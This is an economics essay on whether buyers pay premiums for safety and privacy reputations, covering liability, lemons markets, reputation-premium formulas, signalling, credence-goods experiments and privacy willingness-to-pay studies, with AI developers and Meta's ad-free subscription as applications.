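Liability law could give customers a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers. Suppose a customer would bear none of the $10 billion loss directly, but a court would make it pay a tenth of it because the accident came from its use of the model. The safety measure would then be worth $100,000 a year to this customer, and a safer developer could charge more. The customer also couldn't rely on others to pay for safety, because its choice of model would affect whether victims sued it.

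If developers were liable for harm, a careless one would expect to pay more in damages, so a careful one might have lower costs without charging more. If the law led every developer to take the same care, the public would be safer, but prices might rise across the industry without giving any company a reputation premium.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market quickly, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces together make the companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

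Liability works less well when victims can't show who harmed them. According to Askell and colleagues, it was still uncertain in 2019 who would be liable when an autonomous system injured a member of the public. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, may come from many systems, so a court would struggle to blame any one company. If victims could prove their case only half the time, a developer would expect to pay half as much in damages.

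A developer also can't pay out more than it has. With $2 billion in assets, it can lose at most $2 billion from the $10 billion accident, so the safety measure is worth only $200,000 a year to it. It would refuse to spend $500,000 on the measure, even though society would gain $1 million. Compulsory insurance could make the developer pay for more of the risk in advance, but the largest accidents may be too expensive for insurers too. Askell and colleagues add that if AI advances in sudden leaps, industry rules or international oversight before release may work better than making companies pay afterwards.

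## The view that buyers pay only for what can be checked

A customer who wants privacy may still refuse to pay extra for a promise of it because she can't tell whether the seller will keep the promise. If so, the optimists are right that buyers value protection, even though buyers seldom pay for promises of it, as the sceptics say. A premium then depends on whether the buyer, or someone she trusts, can check what the seller does.

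### How careful sellers leave the market

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, took second-hand cars as an example of what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) In his example, every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose owners' valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000. The average car is then worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so buyers might offer $1,500. But owners who value their cars at more than $1,500 will keep them. The remaining cars are worth only $1,125 to buyers on average, so buyers lower their offer, and more good cars leave the market. However low the offer falls, the cars still for sale are worth, on average, only three-quarters of it to buyers. Eventually no cars are sold, although buyers who knew each car's quality would have bought them all.

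Careful companies can disappear in the same way. Suppose careful online storage costs a company $10 a year per customer, and careless storage costs $8. Customers would pay $13 for storage they knew was careful and $8 for careless storage, but they can't tell which is which. If half the companies are careful, customers would pay up to $10.50. At that price a careful company makes 50 cents per customer and a careless one makes $2.50, so careful companies have a reason to become careless. Once fewer than 40 percent are careful, customers will pay less than $10, and the remaining careful companies lose money.

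Akerlof counts this loss of honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose. An AI developer that exaggerates its safety can therefore hurt careful rivals as well as its own customers.

Most real markets survive because sellers and governments have found remedies. Akerlof lists guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying from the company again. He points out that American chain restaurants are mostly on highways between cities, where few customers know the local alternatives.

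### What a dishonest seller could lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. They assume that courts don't enforce promises about quality, that managers care only about money, and that if a seller cheats one buyer, all buyers know by the time they next shop. Even then, the seller will cheat if the price only covers the cost of good quality. Suppose a storage company charges $10 per customer, and storing goods carefully costs it $10 while storing them carelessly costs $8. It makes no profit by being careful, so it can make $2 from each customer by being careless and lose nothing when they leave.

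The price has to be high enough that the company would rather keep its customers than cheat them. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay to make a seller keep its word. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than other equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

How much extra buyers must pay depends on how likely they are to discover neglect. Let p be the yearly price, cH the cost of serving a customer carefully, cL the lower cost of neglect, and r the interest rate. The detection probability, q, is the chance each year that buyers find out a careless seller has broken its promise. Assume the seller never makes another profit once they find out.

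A careful seller earns p − cH from each customer every year. Each year's wait divides the present value of money by 1 + r, so all these earnings together are worth (p − cH)(1 + r)/r today. A careless seller earns the larger amount p − cL, but has only a 1 − q chance of keeping its customers for another year, so its earnings are worth (p − cL)(1 + r)/(r + q). Honesty pays at least as well as neglect only if:

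p ≥ cH + (r/q)(cH − cL)

The last part of the formula is the premium over the cost of careful service. With the storage company's costs and an interest rate of 10 percent, it grows quickly as detection becomes less likely:

| Yearly chance of detection | Average time until detection | Lowest honest price | Premium over cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 year | $10.20 | $0.20 |
| 10 percent | 10 years | $12 | $2 |
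| 2 percent | 50 years | $20 | $10 |

In the middle row, honesty and neglect are each worth $22 per customer to the company. At a price of $11, honesty would be worth $11 and neglect $16.50, so a company that cared only about money would neglect its customers.

The basic idea comes from Klein and Leffler and from Shapiro. Shapiro's 1980 working paper has the same formula for the case where buyers always discover the quality after one period. He also showed that a lower chance of detection works like a higher interest rate. He derived this from a small, temporary cut in quality, whereas in the calculation above, the seller neglects its customers until they find out and then loses them all. The dollar figures are only illustrative.

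### When the honest price is too high

Customers who value careful storage at $13 will pay $10.20 or $12 for it, but not $20. They also shouldn't offer $13 to a company if they have only a 2 percent chance of catching it being careless, because at that price it would earn more by being careless. They should offer $8, the same as they would if it had promised nothing. With these figures, the market for careful storage disappears once the yearly chance of detection falls below about 1 in 15. Buyers have less reason to pay extra for a promise that is harder to check, because it takes a higher price to make the company keep it.

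Klein and Leffler accept that the price needed to keep sellers honest may exceed what good quality is worth to buyers. They think this is less likely for products such as drugs, where buying more of a poor product doesn't make up for its low quality. In figures they cite from 1978, unbranded products had 7 percent of the ordinary aspirin market but only 1 percent of the children's aspirin market. They suggest that parents pay more for assurance when a bad product could harm a child. The figures are only modest support for this, because sellers of children's aspirin may also have differed in other ways, such as flavour.

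A reputation earns the largest premium over cost when a promise is hard to check, but not too hard. If customers could see the quality before they paid, careful storage would sell for its cost of $10. As detection becomes less likely, the premium rises to $3 and then disappears because customers stop buying. The name of this view is therefore slightly misleading, since buyers will pay for a claim they can't check immediately if they have a good enough chance of eventually learning that it was false.

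Even a company that charges the premium may not be unusually profitable. In Shapiro's model, a new company must sell at the price of the lowest quality until it has proved itself. If buyers can judge its storage after one year, it loses $2 per customer in the first year and then earns a premium of 20 cents a year. At 10 percent interest, those later premiums are worth $2, so they only repay the cost of building the reputation. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982) found that the delay also leads sellers who must choose their quality once and for all to choose a lower one than they would if buyers were fully informed.

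Minimum standards can lower the price that keeps a seller honest. If a law made every storage company spend at least $9 per customer, a cheat could save only $1. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the lowest honest price would then fall from $12 to $11. Shapiro finds that such standards help buyers who want high quality but hurt some who would have preferred the cheapest product.

Growth also gives a company more reason to stay honest, because it has more future customers to lose. If the storage company's sales grew by 5 percent a year, the lowest price at which honesty would be more profitable than cheating would be about $10.95. A company with many products also has more at stake if customers whom it cheats on one product stop buying the others. A bank therefore has some reason to feel safer buying an AI model through a large cloud provider than directly from a young developer.

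### Signals that are expensive to fake

A careful seller can also try to prove its quality by doing something that a careless seller would find too expensive, which economists call costly signalling. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. It assumes, as Klein and Leffler note, that more productive people can get an education at lower cost. Employers can then learn something about a graduate's productivity from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, because less productive people would have found it too costly to finish.

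A signal is informative only if a careful seller gains by sending it and a careless one doesn't. Suppose customers will pay $3 a year more to a storage company they believe is careful, and a company promises $1,000 to any customer whose files leak. If a careful company's customers each have a 0.1 percent chance of a leak each year, the promise costs the company $1 per customer a year on average. If the chance is 1 percent at a careless company, the same promise costs $10. Only the careful company gains by making it. But a statement of principles on a website costs the same whether or not the company follows them.

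But customers can learn from the guarantee only if they can trace leaks to the company. If they trace one leak in ten, the promise costs the careful company 10 cents and the careless one $1, so both gain by making it and customers learn nothing. Shapiro left guarantees out of his model because real ones are imperfect. His example is a washing machine that the buyer expects to last ten years but that is guaranteed for only one.

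Expensive advertising can reassure buyers in a different way, by suggesting that the company has a lot to lose. A television commercial costs a careful company and a careless one the same amount, but Klein and Leffler argue that a company that spends enough on advertising can recover the money only by keeping its customers for years. This also depends on detection, since a careless company that is unlikely to be caught can recover the money just as well. Klein and Leffler cite earlier work by Richard Schmalensee showing that dishonest sellers may even advertise the most.

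A high price can itself signal quality. *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) explains that losing sales hurts a low-quality seller more because its lower costs give it more profit on each sale. Suppose raising the price of storage from $12 to $14 cuts a company's customers from 100 to 50. A careful company that spends $10 per customer earns $200 at either price, while a careless company that spends $8 sees its profit fall from $400 to $300. The paper predicts that the price will fall as more buyers learn the quality for themselves. Such signaling makes a reputation premium harder to identify, because a new company may charge a high price to build a reputation it doesn't yet have.

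A costly action may also be poor evidence of the quality a buyer cares about. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is good evidence that the company will risk revenue for some principles. But a developer with poor data security could have refused the department's demands just as easily, so a bank learns little from the dispute about whether Anthropic would keep its data safe.

### Experiments with experts and their customers

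Keeping sellers honest through reputation is even harder with credence goods, because a cheated buyer may never find out. In their 1973 article, Darby and Karni asked how market conditions and sellers' concern for their reputation affect the amount of fraud.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested several remedies in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Each seller posted prices for a basic treatment and an expensive one. Buyers decided whether to trade without knowing which treatment they needed. The seller then learned what the buyer needed, chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices. Like a dishonest mechanic, a seller could do too little, do more than the buyer needed, or charge for work he hadn't done.

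The experiment varied four conditions. Liability meant the seller had to solve the buyer's problem. Verifiability meant the buyer could see which treatment the seller had provided, and the seller had to charge the price for that treatment. Reputation meant buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Competition meant buyers could choose among several sellers.

In theory, either liability or verifiability should have made the market efficient. In practice, liability made a crucial difference, but verifiability had at best a minor effect, and reputation also had little influence. Competition lowered prices and maximized trade, but without liability, sellers often provided too little, so the market was no more efficient.

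These results seem to count against the idea that buyers mainly need better ways to check, but buyers in the experiment could verify only which treatment they received, not whether it was the one they needed. By contrast, a storage customer already knows she wants her files encrypted, and a reliable check would tell her whether they are. The reputation condition was also weaker than many real reputations, because buyers knew how a seller had treated them but not how it had treated others.

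Reputation did help in experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter discuss. Buyers in those experiments could judge quality after buying, and competition improved the results further. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, but together they fit the idea that reputation works best when buyers eventually learn the quality of what they bought.

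Real experts also seem to treat informed customers differently. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. This may be because surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to people who can question them, although doctors' families may also be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery.

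Later theory gives verification a larger role when sellers are already liable. In *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023) studied experts whose costs of fixing a major problem differ. If buyers can also verify the treatment, experts solve more of the major problems and society is better off overall, even though experts sometimes use an expensive treatment on a minor problem.

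*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports similar experiments in which AI language models played some of the expert sellers. Among human buyers and sellers, liability again made the market more efficient and verifiability did not. When AI models played both sides without liability, they completed no successful transactions, because the sellers set aggressive prices and the buyers didn't trust them.

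In another version, human sellers could hand their decisions to a model and choose its objective. Many told it to maximize the total benefit to buyer and seller, while many others told it to pursue their own profit. When buyers could see these objectives, sellers who had chosen to benefit others won far more business, and the market became very efficient even without liability. This improvement disappeared when the objectives were hidden from buyers.

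This is encouraging evidence that people will reward a trustworthy seller when they can recognise one. But buyers in the experiment received true information about each model's objective, while a real company's customers would have to judge whether its description was accurate. Erlei suggests some regulation may be necessary before such disclosures become more than "cheap talk".

### Rare disasters, departing sellers and confused buyers

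If buyers learn about neglect only from accidents, they can't detect it more often than accidents happen. If neglect caused one visible accident every 1,000 years on average, the lowest price that would keep the storage company honest would be $210 a year, for a service that costs $10 to provide. That $200 premium is larger than any a reputation could plausibly earn.

Accidents are a poor test of honesty because careful companies have them too. Suppose buyers have a 10 percent chance each year of catching a careless company, but also a 2 percent chance of wrongly blaming a careful one and leaving it for good. The lowest price at which honesty is profitable rises from $12 to $13, because an honest company can now lose its buyers too. Inspecting a company's precautions could avoid both missing careless companies and blaming careful ones, which is why audits and tests are especially important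 for AI developers.

A seller that expects to leave the market has less reason to protect its reputation. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows which year will be a seller's last, no premium can keep it honest. In that year it has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat at any price. Buyers therefore refuse to pay extra that year, which leaves the seller with nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

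If buyers don't know when the seller will leave, a premium can still work, but it has to be larger. A storage company with a 10 percent chance each year of closing for unrelated reasons would need to charge about $14.44 rather than $12. A start-up that may run out of money has the same problem. So does an AI developer that expects one breakthrough to settle the competition soon, because future customers matter less to it.

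Buyers may also fail to understand the evidence. Klein and Leffler first assume that buyers know what good quality costs to produce and can work out whether the price is high enough to keep a seller honest. They later accept that real buyers don't know this, but suggest that rules of thumb learned from experience lead to similar behaviour. This suggestion is more convincing for hamburgers, which people buy often and can taste, than for data security.

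If only half the storage company's customers understood the news of a broken promise and left, its lowest honest price would rise from $12 to $16. Sellers can also make the evidence misleading. Klein and Leffler describe how a company might buy a cheap local advertising slot during a national television show, then boast about appearing on the show as if it had paid for a national slot.

Businesses can probably check AI safety claims better than households can. A bank can hire specialists to read a developer's test results and can negotiate penalties for broken promises, while most people who use a chatbot at home can do neither. So if buyers pay for claims they can check, a premium for AI safety should appear first in sales to large companies.

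Households can instead rely on a third party to certify that a product or company meets a standard. But then they need to know whether the certifier is careful, as they do with privacy seals on websites. Akerlof makes a similar point about schools, whose diplomas help able students find work only if employers trust the school. A certifier with many clients has a valuable reputation to protect, but it has little to fear if nobody ever discovers that a company it approved was careless.

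## Do people pay for privacy when their own money is at stake?

In experiments with real purchases, some shoppers pay extra for privacy, but rarely much more than a dollar, and mostly when they can see at a glance which seller offers more of it. These experiments matter here because if people won't pay for privacy even when they are shown exactly what they would get, a company can't expect them to pay for its reputation.

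### Ratings that shoppers can see

Few shoppers read privacy policies, so it is usually hard to tell from their purchases how much they value what the policies promise. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, tried to solve this problem with a search engine that checks each shop's policy for shoppers and rates it from zero to four green boxes. A shop loses boxes if, for example, its policy lets it share customers' financial details or keep customers on marketing lists against their wishes.

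The researchers invited people in Pittsburgh to test what they described as a new shopping search engine, without mentioning privacy. Each participant used her own credit card to buy a pack of eight batteries and a vibrator from real online shops. The researchers chose the vibrator because they expected people to worry about their privacy but still buy it. Each product cost about $15 with delivery. The researchers paid each participant $45 and let her keep the goods and any money left over, so spending more for privacy reduced what she took home. They held back all but $10 until the goods had shipped, to discourage people from cancelling their orders.

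One group saw privacy ratings, shown as green boxes, next to the prices. A second group saw the same boxes but was told they rated how accessible each shop's website was to people with impaired vision. Earlier respondents had said this hardly affected where they shopped. A third group saw no boxes. The cheapest shop always came first and had no rating, and over the next three results the ratings rose with the price.

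*Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), a press release from INFORMS, whose journal published the study, reports that 47.4 percent of battery buyers who saw the ratings chose a "high privacy" shop, compared with 5.6 percent of those who saw no boxes. (Its opening lines wrongly suggest that the 5.6 percent bought from shops with a "no privacy" rating.) For the vibrator, the figures were 33.3 percent and zero. The groups were small. The battery percentages correspond to about nine of 19 buyers and one of 18, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

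People who saw the privacy ratings paid an average of $15.23 for the batteries, 59 cents or about 4 percent more than the $14.64 paid by those who saw no boxes. For the vibrator, the difference was 62 cents, also about 4 percent. The group that saw accessibility ratings paid only four or five cents more than the group without boxes, which could easily be chance. So shoppers were responding to the privacy information and not just to an attractive symbol.

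But the 59 cents does not measure the most these shoppers would have paid. The cheapest battery shop with the top rating charged only 54 or 69 cents more than the cheapest shop overall, depending on the session, so the purchases could not show whether anyone would have paid $5 extra. Some of the 59 cents may also have been unrelated to privacy. The cheapest top-rated shop charged $15.14, which is less than the group's average of $15.23, even though about a fifth of the group bought from shops with no rating. Some shoppers must have paid more than they needed to for the best rating.

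The choice of participants could have affected the result in either direction. The researchers turned away the 12.5 percent of people answering their first questionnaire who saw little or no privacy risk in online shopping, so a random group would probably have paid less for privacy. But two people left the study because of the vibrator and seven more didn't buy it, and some of them might have paid the most for privacy.

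Shoppers said they were much more worried about privacy when buying the vibrator than the batteries, yet they paid almost the same premium. The top-rated shop charged $1.18 or $1.46 more than the cheapest shop for the vibrator, a larger gap than for the batteries. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people may have been willing to pay around 50 cents for better privacy but not much more than a dollar, whatever they were buying. If so, the premium would not stay at 4 percent as prices rose. On a $1,000 phone, 4 percent would be $40, and this experiment gives no evidence that shoppers would pay that much.

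### When shoppers have to notice for themselves

Shoppers had no ratings to help them in the German DVD experiment that Solove criticises. In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010) offered 225 students in Berlin the chance to buy one DVD from either of two branches of the same retailer, with the two order forms side by side. Both forms asked for name, postal address and email address. The "Frankfurt" form also asked for date of birth and monthly income, while the "Cologne" form asked for year of birth and favourite colour. The students received €6 for attending and €7 off any DVD they bought, and paid the rest themselves.

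In one experiment, 74 students bought a DVD from one of two stores. When the store that asked for their income was one euro cheaper than the store that asked for their favourite colour, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. They seem to have chosen it for the lower price rather than because they didn't mind sharing their income, since most of them later said they were less willing to reveal their income than their favourite colour.

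The result at equal prices is harder to explain. Fifteen students bought from Frankfurt and 17 from Cologne, so about half of the buyers gave away more sensitive information and got nothing in return. Eight of the 15 Frankfurt customers said they were less willing to reveal their income than their favourite colour, and only one said the opposite. All 13 who rated Frankfurt's privacy practices were dissatisfied with them. The students did not protect themselves by lying either, since all but one of those who had to state an income gave a plausible figure.

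Beresford and colleagues conclude that either the students' complaints or their choices are no guide to what they want. But many students may have noticed the income question too late. They had printed copies of both forms but chose a branch before filling in its form on the screen, so they could have skimmed past the question on paper and minded it only when they had to answer. Also, with only 32 buyers, the share of all such students who would choose Cologne could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 69 percent.

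A larger experiment with cinema tickets suggests that people do prefer privacy when it costs nothing. Sören Preibusch, one of the researchers in the DVD experiment, ran it with Nicola Jentzsch and Andreas Harasser for the European Union's network security agency, ENISA. *Privacy economics*, Preibusch's post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes a laboratory experiment with 443 people in Berlin and a field experiment with more than 2,300. Every buyer had to give a name, a date of birth and an email address. One of the two sellers also required either a mobile phone number or permission to send marketing emails. The researchers checked the details, so buyers couldn't invent a number.

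When two sellers charged the same price, between 62 and 83 percent of buyers chose the one that asked for less personal information. When that seller charged 50 cents more, most buyers chose the other. Twenty-nine percent paid the extra 50 cents to keep their phone number private, but only 9 percent paid it to avoid marketing emails. This difference seems reasonable, because an unwanted email is easier to ignore than an unwanted call.

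Preibusch calls privacy a "win-win" for online shops and their customers. His figures are stronger evidence that privacy attracts customers than that it supports a higher price. Suppose 100 people want a ticket, and the more private seller makes a profit of €1 on each one at the ordinary price. If both sellers charge the same and 62 people choose the more private one, it earns €62. If it charges 50 cents more and keeps only 29 buyers, it earns €43.50. With these figures, raising the price would increase its profit only if it normally made less than about 44 cents per ticket. A seller with a larger margin would earn more by matching its rival's price.

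### Selling data and paying to protect it

In the gift card experiment by Acquisti and colleagues, shoppers were more likely to give up $2 for privacy if they already had it. About half of those who started with the anonymous card turned down an extra $2, while fewer than a tenth of those who started with the $12 card paid $2 for anonymity. A buyer who chooses the more expensive cinema ticket could describe her choice either way, as paying 50 cents to protect her phone number or as turning down 50 cents for it, and she ends up with the same ticket and the same money.

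The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losing something than about gaining the same thing. Suppose a shopper values anonymity at $1.50 and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. If she starts with the anonymous card, swapping means giving up anonymity, which feels like losing $3, to gain $2, so she keeps it. If she starts with the $12 card, swapping means giving up $2, which feels like losing $4, to gain anonymity worth $1.50. She keeps that card too, even though she values anonymity the same in both cases.

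Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, suggested another explanation to Acquisti and colleagues. People may ask a high price for their data to signal that their dignity is not for sale, and offer little to protect that data because they think they shouldn't have to pay for privacy. If he is right, a company that charges extra for privacy may annoy the customers who care most about it.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result. When another group chose between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 card linked to the shopper's name, 95.7 percent took the anonymous card, which was better for both money and privacy.

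Acquisti and colleagues estimate that shoppers valued anonymity about 5.5 times as highly when selling it as when buying it, compared with an average of about 2.9 times in studies of ordinary goods. They assumed that everyone who chose the anonymous card valued anonymity at exactly $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing, so the estimate is the share of people who refused to sell divided by the share who paid. The figure is only a rough guide, because a shopper who would have paid $1.90 counts as valuing her privacy at nothing.

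The difference could still matter a great deal to a company. Out of 1,000 customers who behaved like these shoppers, 521 would keep a private standard plan when offered $2 off in return for their data, but only 97 would pay $2 extra for privacy if the standard plan collected their data. AT&T could have described the $29 difference between its broadband plans as a discount for customers who let it monitor them or as a charge for those who refused, and the wording might have affected how many people paid.

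An earlier experiment found much less interest in privacy, both when people could sell their information and when they could pay to protect it. In *When 25 Cents is too much*, Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) gave 47 participants at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly students, a short quiz and recorded their weight. Each participant received one offer to sell either their quiz result or their weight, and one chance to pay to protect the other. The price was $1 in some sessions and 25 cents in others. At the end, with participants facing each other in a conference room, an experimenter read out any information that they had sold or hadn't paid to protect.

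Forty-three of the 47 sold their information, and only one paid for protection. (The paper's summary puts the number who refused to sell or chose to protect at six, but its figures for the separate sessions add up to five.) These choices are compatible with a gap between buying and selling prices but can't establish one, because almost everyone preferred the money in both cases. As Grossklags and Acquisti point out, the information may have been too harmless. People in the same room can already guess each other's weight fairly well.

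The participants' answers to hypothetical questions differed sharply from their real choices. On average, they said they would want at least $31.80 to reveal their weight but would pay no more than 80 cents to protect it. Yet 24 of the 26 people who had just received a real offer for their weight had sold it for $1 or less, and 12 of the 26 then gave a hypothetical price that contradicted their decision. On average, participants said they would want $2,291 to reveal how many sexual partners they had had and would pay $12.10 to protect that information, but a few enormous answers probably account for most of the $2,291.

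Experiments with real money don't settle the question either, because the way researchers ask affects the price. Grossklags and Acquisti compare their results with an auction in which people asked for an average of $74.06 to reveal their weight. In another experiment, people would sell much the same information for 25 cents. The auction allowed bids of up to $100, which may have suggested to bidders that the information was worth a lot.

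### Paying to be certain

In most of these experiments, participants could only guess what harm giving up their data might cause. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) gave a data leak a definite cost and offered people a label that guaranteed no leak.

The 610 participants used an imaginary online shop and earned coins, with 50 coins worth $1. A standard basket of products earned them 20 coins, and a basket personalised by an AI system earned them 35. To get the personalised basket, they had to let the AI use some of their personal data. The data might then leak to another seller's pricing algorithm, which would charge them 30 coins more for a later purchase. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent. For comparison, about a third of the participants faced a random surcharge of the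 same size and odds, with no leak.

When people knew the odds, about half chose the AI, whether they faced a leak or a random surcharge. The AI was worth more on average, 26 coins against 20, so many people seem to have avoided it because they disliked risk of any kind. When they knew only the range, the threat of a leak deterred more people than the surcharge did. Fifty-six percent chose the AI if they faced the surcharge, 42 percent if the leak would reveal their preferences about risk, time and sharing money, and 34 percent if it would reveal their gender, age and income. The difference between 42 and 34 percent could be due to chance.

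A company could therefore gain customers by telling people how likely a leak is, even if it does nothing to reduce the risk. But customers would have to believe the company. Participants in the experiment had no reason to doubt what the researchers told them.

Participants then bid between 0 and 30 coins for the label, which would remove the risk of a leak in a second round with a new shop. The researchers drew the price at random, using the method described earlier. The average bid was close to 15 coins, or 30 cents. People who had chosen the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins, and the others bid 13.6.

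Bids above 15 coins are surprising because the personalised basket was worth only 15 coins more than the standard one. A participant who paid 16 coins for the label and then used the AI would end up with 19 coins, but she could have had 20 by refusing the AI and buying nothing. Someone who knew the risk was 30 percent and cared only about money should have bid just 9 coins, 30 percent of the 30-coin loss. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people strongly prefer certainty about their privacy and will overpay for it.

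The bids are weaker evidence about privacy than this suggests. People bid about as much to avoid the random surcharge as others bid to prevent a leak, so they seem to have bid mostly to avoid losing money. The average bid of fifteen coins was also exactly halfway between the lowest and highest bids allowed. People who had no idea what the label was worth and picked numbers at random would have averaged the same.

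Some of the experiment's other results suggest that people dislike leaks for reasons other than the money they lose. Participants learned whether their data had leaked and could then change their bids. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about three or four coins on average, while those who had lost the surcharge lottery hardly changed theirs. The increase is worth only six or seven cents, but it better measures what people would pay for privacy beyond the money it saves them.

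People who had suffered a leak were also more likely to use the AI in the second round. Erlei and colleagues think these people may have become resigned to leaks. But only people who used the AI in the first round could suffer a leak, so the result may just show that people who like personalised products keep choosing them.

A real label would probably earn less than this one. Erlei and colleagues note that their label worked perfectly and the cost of a leak was immediate and easy to calculate. In reality, the harm may come years later or never. Labels can also be wrong. Erlei and colleagues cite research that found differences between Apple's privacy labels for apps and the apps' privacy policies. If a label only halved the 30 percent risk, it would save a user an average of 4.5 coins, or 9 cents.

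### What makes people pay

The table shows what happened when people had to pay for more privacy.

| Experiment | Extra cost of privacy | How buyers learned about it | What they paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, batteries | 54 or 69 cents on about $15 | Rating next to each price | 47% chose a top-rated shop; average premium 59 cents |
| Tsai and colleagues, vibrator | $1.18 or $1.46 on about $15 | Rating next to each price | 33% chose a top-rated shop; average premium 62 cents |
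| Beresford and colleagues, DVDs | €1 | Questions on two order forms | 3 of 42 buyers (7%) paid |
| Light Blue Touchpaper, tickets and phone numbers | €0.50 | What each seller asked for | 29% paid |
| Light Blue Touchpaper, tickets and marketing emails | €0.50 | What each seller asked for | 9% paid |
| Acquisti and colleagues, starting with the $12 card | $2 | Written description of each card | 9.7% paid |
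| Grossklags and Acquisti, quiz score or weight | 25 cents or $1 | Direct question | 1 of 47 (2%) paid |
| Erlei and colleagues, label against leaks | Bids of up to 60 cents | Detailed instructions | Average bid about 30 cents, and similar with no leak to prevent |

The best evidence that visibility matters comes from the ratings experiment, because the groups saw the same shops and prices and differed only in what the search engine showed them about the shops. A comparison with the DVD experiment also suggests that visibility matters. A third of the people who saw ratings paid at least $1.18 more to buy a vibrator privately, while only 7 percent of the students in the DVD experiment paid €1 to keep their income private. But the products were very different, and the ratings experiment had excluded people who didn't care about privacy.

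Visibility can't create a premium by itself. Grossklags and Acquisti asked people directly whether they wanted to pay, and almost nobody did. People also have to care what would happen to their data. The ratings may also have helped with this, because they showed shoppers which shop was better, whereas the students using the order forms had to decide whether a question about income mattered.

Being certain that their data is safe does not make people pay for privacy either. A student who bought from Cologne could be sure that the shop would never misuse her income, because she never told it her income. No promise from a trusted company could be as reliable, yet hardly anyone paid one euro for that certainty. Doubt may do more to keep people away from a product than certainty does to raise its price. It kept participants away when they knew only roughly how likely a leak was.

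Demand also falls quickly as the price of privacy rises. In the ticket experiment, a price difference of 50 cents cut the private seller's share of buyers from at least 62 percent to at most 29 percent. The drop was large because many people preferred privacy only slightly, and would choose it when it was free but give it up to save 50 cents.

None of these experiments measured the value of a company's reputation. Tsai and colleagues chose shops that participants were unlikely to know, so that familiar names wouldn't affect the results, and Beresford and colleagues used two branches of one retailer. These were sensible ways to isolate privacy, but the results mainly suggest an upper limit on the value of a reputation. A shopper, like the bank choosing between AI models, should pay less for a promise she doubts than for protection she is certain to get.

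### Would the premium last in a shop?

Experiments usually make it easier for shoppers to take privacy into account than ordinary shops do. Shoppers in Pittsburgh had a sheet on the desk explaining the green boxes in the privacy ratings, and 92 percent of those shown the ratings noticed them. An ordinary shop could advertise its own good rating, but it can't make a search engine show its rivals' bad ones.

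Shoppers may also be more careful with money they have earned. In the battery, gift card and label studies, the researchers provided the money. Participants could keep what they didn't spend, so their choices had real financial consequences, but people often spend unexpected money more freely than their wages.

The ticket experiment provides the best test outside the laboratory. According to Preibusch, the field results followed the same trends as the laboratory results, except that the private seller did even better when prices were equal. However, the 2,300 participants made only 139 transactions across several versions of the experiment, too few to show precisely how many people would pay extra.

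People might keep paying small premiums because few add them up. Someone who pays 59 cents extra on 50 purchases a year spends about $30 on privacy, twice the median amount among people in the Gmail survey who were willing to pay anything. A subscription service has to charge the whole amount at once, which may make the same protection seem expensive.

Habit could also help. Most participants in the ticket experiment bought two tickets, and 93 percent of them bought both from the same seller. If shoppers behave this way elsewhere, a company may need to draw their attention to privacy only once to keep them for several purchases. But a cheaper rival that won the first sale would gain the same advantage.

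Competition is a greater threat to the premium. If a race to the top gave every shop four green boxes, the premium would disappear. Shops might earn the boxes by treating data more carefully, which would benefit their customers. But the search engine rates only the written policy, so a careless shop could also get four boxes by publishing a better policy and ignoring it.

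## What privacy reputations have earned companies

Companies' asking prices for privacy have ranged from about a euro for a phone app to €12.99 a month for Facebook and Instagram. Hardly any of these prices show what a good reputation is worth, because companies usually sell privacy together with something else, such as having no adverts. The evidence that companies lose money when they leak data is clearer.

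### Paying Meta for privacy

In November 2023, Meta began offering Europeans a monthly subscription to use Facebook and Instagram without adverts. Meta does not use subscribers' information for advertising, according to its *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in Europe* (2023). At first, everyone else had to accept personalised adverts to keep using the services for free. Meta announced a British version in September 2025 and introduced it in January 2026.

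| Start of price | Region | Monthly price on the web | Monthly price in the apps | Each additional account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | EU and nearby countries | €9.99 | €12.99 | From March 2024, €6 (web) or €8 (apps) |
| November 2024 | EU and nearby countries | €5.99 | €7.99 | €4 or €5 |
| January 2026 | United Kingdom | £2.99 | £3.99 | £2 or £3 |

Subscribing through the apps costs more because Apple and Google charge Meta fees. From March 2024, someone with one Facebook and one Instagram account had to pay €15.99 a month on the web, or about €192 a year. Almost nobody in the Gmail survey said they would pay that much for privacy.

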